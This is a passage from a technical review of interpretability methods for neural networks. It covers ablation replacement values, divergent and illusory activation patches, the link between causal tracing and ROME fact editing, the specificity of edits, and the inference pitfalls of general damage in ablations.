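- Averaging over more sentences to compute the mean raised them.
- Scores were higher when the giver's name came first in the opening clause.

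The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The published average conceals this variation.

A tiny transformer shows why there may be no single correct replacement value. It computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". Researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it, so they know what every part does. One connection carries information about token positions, which the network needs but which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the connection's value with zeros removes the information and breaks the network.

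Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, which explains why their search algorithm, ACDC, did well with zeros and badly with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to contain only the connections that matter under resampling. ACDC and two other methods, which they adapted to work on connections, then recovered it perfectly. ACDC had failed earlier because it searched with one kind of ablation but was scored against a circuit defined using another.

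The same mismatch can spoil attribution patching, because its estimates must use the same replacement value as the experiment. In Dhawan's fly-vision network, estimates that used zeros had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects of mean ablation, compared with 0.872 for estimates that used the mean. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers still often leave the replacement value unstated.

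### How ordinary values make an unnatural activation

Using values from real prompts doesn't guarantee a realistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with activations that have just two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two points in the disc, c + (u₁, u₂) and c + (v₁, v₂), and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other:

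patched point = c + (u₁, v₂)

squared distance from the centre = u₁² + v₂²

Both original points lie in the disc, so u₁² + u₂² and v₁² + v₂² are at most r², but u₁² + v₂² can exceed r². For example, if the original points are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r), the patched point is c + (r, r). It lies outside the disc, at a distance of r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre.

The argument extends to more dimensions and to any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. In a network, the coordinates could be the activations of two neurons. Each value is normal by itself, but the model may never produce the two together.

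Grant and colleagues call this divergence and found it in three kinds of intervention. The first adds the difference between two classes' average activations. The second rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into a small number of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, change the output as a hypothesis predicts. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that divergence alone doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

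### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from the activations a model normally produces is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For a layer with weight matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to the input leaves the output the same. For example, if a unit adds two inputs with equal weight, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has no effect. A later layer might also use only the sign of a value, so an unusual size doesn't matter.

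Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. In the example with two inputs, the patch doesn't affect a claim about the unit's output, but it would matter to a claim about one of the inputs, because it changes what each input contributes.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can influence the output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and computes three units:

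unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activations should turn them into class A.

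| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches give the expected answer, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

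A patch can also have effects that an experiment can miss. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an extra input from the context to the network. After the first patch, the network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but answers C above that. Without the patch, no context value below 1 could produce C. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this change.

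One possible safeguard is to move each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In the example, this cancels the first patch's effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But the safeguard moves the second patched activation to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and cancels that patch's effect too, even though the patch worked through a unit that class A normally uses. That point is the average of the two class A activations, and its score is 0. An average of natural activations can therefore behave unlike any of them, so this safeguard can also remove effects that work through normally used units.

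Their main remedy changes how DAS searches for directions. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended properties, and penalise the search for straying from that average:

penalty = ½ × (squared distance between patched activation and average) − ½ × (cosine similarity between them)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Grant and colleagues add this penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, to the usual DAS objective with an adjustable weight. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small weights reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They also tested the penalty alone, restricted to the relevant directions, on a synthetic ten-class task. This version cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and found directions that worked better on classes outside the training set.

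The penalty discourages all divergence, harmless or not, and doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction carries a particular risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. A direction is a vector v of length 1. Patching along it changes only how far the activation extends in that direction:

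patched activation = original + (p_source − p_original) × v

Here p is the activation's projection onto v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The patch can change the output only if the two prompts have different projections and movement along v affects later layers. The illusion arises when v gets these two properties from two unrelated directions.

Their example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden values:

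hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The original hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the source values are (5, 0, 5).

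| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁, disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂, dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃, the signal | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, and their difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from h₁. Multiplying this difference by v adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, but the change in h₂ adds 4 to it. Variation in a disconnected direction has therefore activated a dormant one. The output is the same as when patching the real signal, although the patch creates a state, (3, 2, 1), that the network never produces.

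MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task. They used DAS to find two directions that represent which name comes first, one among the neurons of the MLP block and one in the residual stream. Both were at the last token in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again, which should make little difference if the direction is genuine.

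| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Patching the whole MLP block didn't move the answer towards the other name, which fits the earlier finding that this block contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction creates a route that the model doesn't normally use. They found similar directions in factual recall and showed that patching along one is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit. An edit could therefore also succeed in a place where the model doesn't store the fact.

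### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that information can be spread over many neurons, including along directions that don't affect the next layer, and that DAS is meant to find such patterns.

They also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. In the small network, they split h₃, the direction that carries the signal, into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify h₃ as illusory.

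The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but this calculation uses the connected part without rescaling it. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. However, the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction points the same way, because the network's output depends on only one combination of hidden values. That direction therefore passes too, and the test can't separate the two in this case. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in their example are artificial, because rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction play the part of the genuine one.

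The disagreement over GPT-2 is mostly about what counts as a successful patch. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers, given that the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They also warn that a percentage fall in the logit difference can make a tiny change look large. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. But IOI prompts are rarely so close to a tie. The average logit difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of that size could together flip the answer.

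Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could succeed by memorising that pair without representing anything general. The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author. It reports that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

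Both sides therefore accept that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway, but they disagree about whether this is a misleading artefact or a real feature of the model's representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch could expose one of them. They find this implausible as a general explanation because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

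### Testing with planted pathways

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows which pathways a trained model uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The planted units stay inactive on every test prompt, leaving the models' answers unchanged, but can fire when a patch pushes later layers into an unusual state. Repeating a patch with these units switched off shows whether its success depended on them. The tasks are choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

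Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not identify the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked a misleading success as more unusual than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, where chance is 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. This is a problem for remedies that only keep the patched activation close to natural ones.

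Searching for directions made the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS, which searches for directions, on models with planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes on the task were misleading, even with the penalty.

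They also developed a test that doesn't require a planted pathway. After a patch, it restricts each later MLP neuron to the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer. If the preference for that answer shrinks sharply, the patch relied on abnormal activity. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard methods failed this test, and none from ordinary activation patching did. DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded its usual direction and the main direction of natural variation, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement failed the test.

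The low rates are reassuring for ordinary patching on these tasks, but the test missed almost all misleading successes when the planted pathway kept each neuron in range and only their combination was unnatural. It detected at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. The results also don't establish how common the problem is inside MLP blocks, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions.

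## Whether a localisation predicts where an edit will work

Researchers who know where a model recalls a fact might expect to know where to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by altering one MLP layer. Causal tracing had pointed to the early-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, so they edited a layer in that range.

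The argument has three steps:

1. Restoring a layer's clean activations brings back the right answer, so the layer carries information about the fact.
2. The layer carries this information because its weights store the fact.
3. Changing those weights is the best way to change the fact.

The first step follows from the patching result, apart from the problems with noise described earlier. The second step needs more evidence, because earlier layers may have produced the information. The third step needs a comparison with edits to other layers, because even if one layer stores the fact, a change elsewhere might override it.

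### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the subject's last token form a key, k\*, which W turns into a value that the block adds to the residual stream. ROME uses gradient descent to find a new value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer, then alters W so that k\* produces v\*. The edit changes the output for any key k by:

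(v\* − Wk\*) × s(k), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)·k / (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*

Here the matrix C records how keys vary together across ordinary text. For the edited fact, s is 1 and the block outputs v\*. A key with s = 0 is unaffected, but one with s = 0.6 receives 60% of the change, even if it belongs to a fact nobody meant to edit. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers.

### Edit success and tracing effects

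Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the third step on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model knew from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, which pairs each fact with a false new answer. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in windows of five. They then used ROME to edit one layer at a time, trying nine layers in all, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

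rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Edits there tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

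Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But the ceiling can't explain everything, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in how well ROME's edits carried over to paraphrased prompts, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

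The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Editing problems closer to tracing

Inserting a false answer differs from tracing, which restores a true answer to a noisy prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers. The last column shows the largest share of variance in edit success, for any of these methods, that tracing explained beyond layer choice.

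| Editing problem | Aim | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make a false answer more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer more likely on a noisy prompt | 3.2 points |

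The result for erasure is surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help to delete it. Fact forcing, which shares tracing's noisy input and goal, showed the strongest link. Even in the best case for tracing, though, layer choice alone explained 63.4% of the variance. Fact forcing also has little practical use.

The best layer to edit also depends on how success is measured. An edit to an island's location might lead the model to describe the island as a university campus. To detect such changes, Hase and colleagues had the original model continue prompts of the form "[subject] is a" and measured how much the edit lowered the probability of those continuations. On this measure, editing later layers generally worked better, roughly the reverse of the pattern on their other measures.

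### Why the link might fail

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where activations carry information about a fact is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will alter the model's answer. A localisation could therefore be correct without helping anyone choose a layer to edit.

They also suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that accumulates in others. This would explain why ROME works at almost every layer, but they find it puzzling because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. The subspace illusion may explain how this happens, since an edit might activate a normally dormant pathway.

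An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, fits the idea of an override. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream to logits after each layer to see when an answer emerged. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first word of "South Africa" became the top token at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", the new answer was the top token by layer 24. The model therefore processed the new fact differently from the old one. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another difference, which is that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome brings up Rome more readily than it used to bring up Paris.

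A third possibility is that the traced location is partly an artefact. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak depends heavily on the corruption method and metric. Benz and colleagues found that it can also depend on wording. For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, tracing selected layers 16, 12 and 20. The prompts were few and hand-picked, but a storage site shouldn't move when the wording changes. But adding noise can't be the whole explanation, because locating facts by zeroing activations predicted edit success no better.

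### Averages over many facts

Defenders of tracing can reply that it was meant to find a good region on average, not the best layer for each fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped show that the subject's last token matters, and that ROME works better at that token than at others.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared average tracing effects with average edit success across layers in models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Editing worked best at the subject's last token, as tracing suggested. They chose the layers for their own edits by trying different layers.

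Tracing individual facts may add so little because one layer can suit nearly every fact in a dataset. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer for each fact, using three models and five datasets, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, edits to Llama 2 succeeded 99.95% of the time with the single layer and 100% with individually chosen layers. The gap was wider for GPT-2 XL on a dataset of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0%.

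In their tests, the layers that tracing selected did better than random layers but slightly worse than those selected by a gradient-based method, which raised the overall score in GPT-2 XL by about 2% on average. Tracing also sometimes took about as long as trying every layer. Testing edits on a small sample is faster, and layers chosen on 10% of a dataset did nearly as well on the other 90% as the best layers for that 90%.

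*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a result in tracing's favour. In Gemma 3, edits to layers selected by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers. The gain is small, and the last three layers are a weak alternative, given how badly ROME did at the last layer of GPT-J.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, while *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that Hase and colleagues' results make this compute-intensive step hard to justify.

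### Inferring the location from the edit

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads worked much better than doing the same to random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right heads.

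The difference disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads were often as effective as edits to the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a small advantage only when the model scored fixed answers instead of writing its own.

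These heads were identified with probes, not patching, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about causal tracing. But it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is localised at the edited site unless edits of the same strength fail elsewhere.

### Testing whether an edit is specific

An edit should also leave other facts unchanged. CounterFact tests this with neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit changes the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, a neighbourhood prompt might ask about another landmark in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's new answer.

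*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed that this test was too easy. Its prompts don't mention the edited subject, but mentioning it can trigger side effects. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium, mentioning the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The score also compares only two answers, so it misses changes in the probability of related words such as "Vatican".

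Their harder version, CounterFact+, states the edit before each neighbourhood prompt. The table shows the neighbourhood scores.

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 71% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

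The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because the added sentence has just mentioned the new answer. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models' scores on the same test. For ROME in GPT-J, this gap grows from 4 points to 30.

The harder test also moves fine-tuning from the lowest score, or tied for lowest, to the highest of the three methods. But fine-tuning's edits carry over less well to paraphrases, so it may seem more specific partly because it changes the fact less thoroughly.

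To detect changes in the probabilities of other words, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' predictions on the neighbourhood prompts. In GPT-J, stating the edit before each prompt multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for fine-tuning.

### Predicting which facts an edit disturbs

Neighbourhood prompts cover only facts with an obvious connection to the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict ripple effects, meaning unintended changes to other facts, wherever they occur. Their measure, CLARE, estimates the entanglement of two facts from the unedited model:

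entanglement = (h₁ · h₂) / (length of h₁ × length of h₂)

Each h is the residual-stream vector at the last token of one fact's subject, taken from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recall. The result is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is at most 1.

ROME's formula suggests why similarity might matter, because a fact whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key receives part of the change. CLARE's similarity measure matches this overlap only approximately, since it compares residual-stream vectors rather than keys, and ROME's matrix C adjusts for patterns common to many keys.

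The researchers collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs, each with a fact to edit and a control fact. They applied five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and measured the change in the control fact's logits and in the log-probability of its original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods. It also includes results for GradSim, an earlier measure that compares the two facts' gradients.

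| Model | Logit shift: CLARE | Logit shift: GradSim | Log-probability change: CLARE | Log-probability change: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

These correlations probably overstate how well CLARE would do on randomly chosen pairs, because the researchers selected pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts. The figures for Llama 3 are also uncertain, because a layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper, apparently of the same pairs, gives correlations with the logit shift of only 0.62 to 0.71, even at the best layer.

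Ripple effects were small for pairs of facts with a similarity below about 0.7 and rose sharply above that. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above this threshold with 1,257 other facts, more than any other fact in the collection. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A test limited to facts about the edited subject would miss most of these links.

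A high similarity score indicates a risk that editing one fact will alter another, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London altered the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. Two prompts with similar wording might have similar activations and respond similarly to an edit without sharing a stored fact. The researchers propose using the clusters to choose which facts an editing method should protect, but they have not built a method that does this.

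CLARE does not rely much on tracing to find the right layer. When the researchers instead used the layer one-third of the way through each model, its correlations with the logit shift stayed within 0.015 of those at the best layer.

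## General damage mistaken for a specific effect

An edit that disturbs unrelated facts is a faulty edit. When an ablation disturbs unrelated behaviours, the fault is more likely to lie in the conclusion that researchers draw from it. They often reason like this:

1. Ablating component C destroys behaviour B.
2. So C implements B.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because ablating C might destroy every other behaviour as well. The argument also needs the premise that ablating C leaves other behaviours mostly intact. An experiment that measures only B can't establish this.

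### Parts that everything depends on

The most extreme counterexamples are single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one weight from a model with billions can raise its perplexity about a thousandfold and cut its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing uniformly among 10 tokens.

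Apple's *the super weight*, a summary of this work, describes how one weight can have such a broad effect. The weight, usually in an early MLP block, produces one very large activation that persists through all the later layers and keeps the probability of common words such as "the" low. Without it, those words displace the meaningful ones. A researcher who removed the weight and checked only whether the model still answered "Mary" would probably see the behaviour vanish, even though the weight isn't specific to indirect objects.

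Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, did little harm, so the super weight's size doesn't explain its importance. Apple also reports that the large activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Patching it from one prompt into another should therefore change almost nothing, even though removing it ruins the model.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model only has to choose among four fixed answers, so it can do fairly well on these questions after losing the ability to write. Checking for general damage with such a test would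 have badly underestimated it.

Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the collapse is not universal. But a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, so these models may have super weights that the study did not remove.

Small groups of neurons can be just as critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that masking three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, and that masking critical neurons caused failure on every type of task tested.

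Ablating the first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a less extreme case, but it may also cause general damage that looks specific to the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues ablated this block, the logit difference changed sign, so the model favoured "John" over "Mary". By the argument above, the block would be a central part of the mechanism for finding indirect objects. A commenter on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggests, with medium confidence, that the block works almost as part of the embedding and holds most of the information about which token is at each position. If so, ablating it leaves later heads unable to tell the names apart, and it should also harm any other task that depends on the words in the prompt.

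### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the same kind of experiment on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

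| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

Of the 1,945 transistors that at least one game needed, 80% were needed by all three. A researcher who tested only Donkey Kong would have mistaken all of those for transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

Testing the other games rules out these transistors, but even the transistors that stopped only one game are not specialised for it. They perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits. Jonas and Kording therefore call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading, and doubt that such findings would generalise to other games. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat a single mathematical operation, because a game combines too many operations.

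The missing premise is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that C is specific to B. If ablating C harms B and spares the other behaviours tested, C matters more to B than to those behaviours, but it might still perform an operation that some untested behaviour also needs.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. If damage to one brain area impairs speech but not vision, they call the result a single dissociation. If damage to a second area impairs vision but not speech, the two results form a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

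A single dissociation, in which an ablation harms one task and spares another, can arise because one task is more fragile. Suppose any ablation adds some noise to the model's predictions, and the model barely manages task X but does task Y easily. Ablating almost anything will then harm X and spare Y. A second ablation that harms Y and spares X rules out this explanation. If the two ablations differed only in severity, the one that did enough damage to impair Y should have impaired X too.

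In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, researchers disabled the hidden units of a small network one at a time and tested it on real and made-up words. Every ablation caused slightly more errors on made-up words than on real ones, which could simply mean that made-up words are harder. Disabling one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both kinds of word. Someone who tested only real words could have mistaken it for a unit that stores vocabulary.

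*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to a double dissociation. The researchers looked for the neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating those for a language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models still reasoned mostly correctly but made grammatical errors. Ablating neurons for physical reasoning instead left the sentences well formed but the conclusions wrong. The figures for language neurons are the best case, because those neurons were the most selective group.

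*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for tasks that put language to use, and the results were less clear-cut. The two groups did not separate by how many connections the circuits shared, but they separated somewhat by whether one task's circuit could perform another task.

Comparing damage to two abilities also requires a common scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated one part of a model at a time to see whether comprehension and production suffered differently. It used the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions to control for the overall severity of each ablation, but still withdrew two of its summary statistics. One depended on how the two scores were scaled, and the other came from a term that appeared in both scores.

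### Damage that looks like recovery

In a denoising experiment, general damage can pass for success. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch wrecks the model so thoroughly that every token gets the same logit. The difference is now 0, so the normalised effect is:

(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 4/8 = 0.5

The patch scores 50% recovery without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this because the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that pushes the predictions towards uniform lowers that probability and raises the logit difference.

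The problem is visible in other metrics. The table continues the example, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 90% probability for the favoured answer in the clean and corrupted runs.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Wrecked by the patch | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | 0 | 50% |
| Probability of the right answer | 90% | 1.6% | 0.002% | −2% |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −0.1 | −4.1 | −10.8 | −168% |

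The right answer is far less likely after the patch than before it. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary would also show no recovery. But if the experimenter counts the model as correct whenever it ranks the right answer above one chosen alternative, a model that ranks the two at random will be correct half the time, and the patch again scores 50%.

The same patch would look like a success in a noising experiment. It would lower the clean run's logit difference from 4 to 0, and the experimenter might conclude that the patched component was necessary for the behaviour.

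### The donor control

A patch can also restore the right answer without carrying the relevant information. The donor control tests for this by repeating the patch with an activation from an unrelated clean run. Suppose patching an activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt raises the logit of "Rome" relative to "Paris". An activation from a prompt about a landmark in Berlin contains nothing about Rome, but it may still raise this difference by lowering the logit of "Paris". Only the Colosseum activation's effect beyond that of the Berlin activation is evidence that it carried information about the Colosseum.

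Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, applied this control to maths problems. Tai added misleading material to each prompt, such as a distracting riddle or worked examples with wrong answers, and kept the problems where this changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Tai then overwrote the hidden state at one layer while the model generated the first token of its response. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer.

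| Source of the patch | Qwen2.5-7B, riddle (31 problems) | Llama 3 8B, wrong examples (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, clean prompt | 61% | 63% |
| One unrelated problem, clean prompt | 55% | – |
| Random numbers with a matching spread | 39% | 23% |
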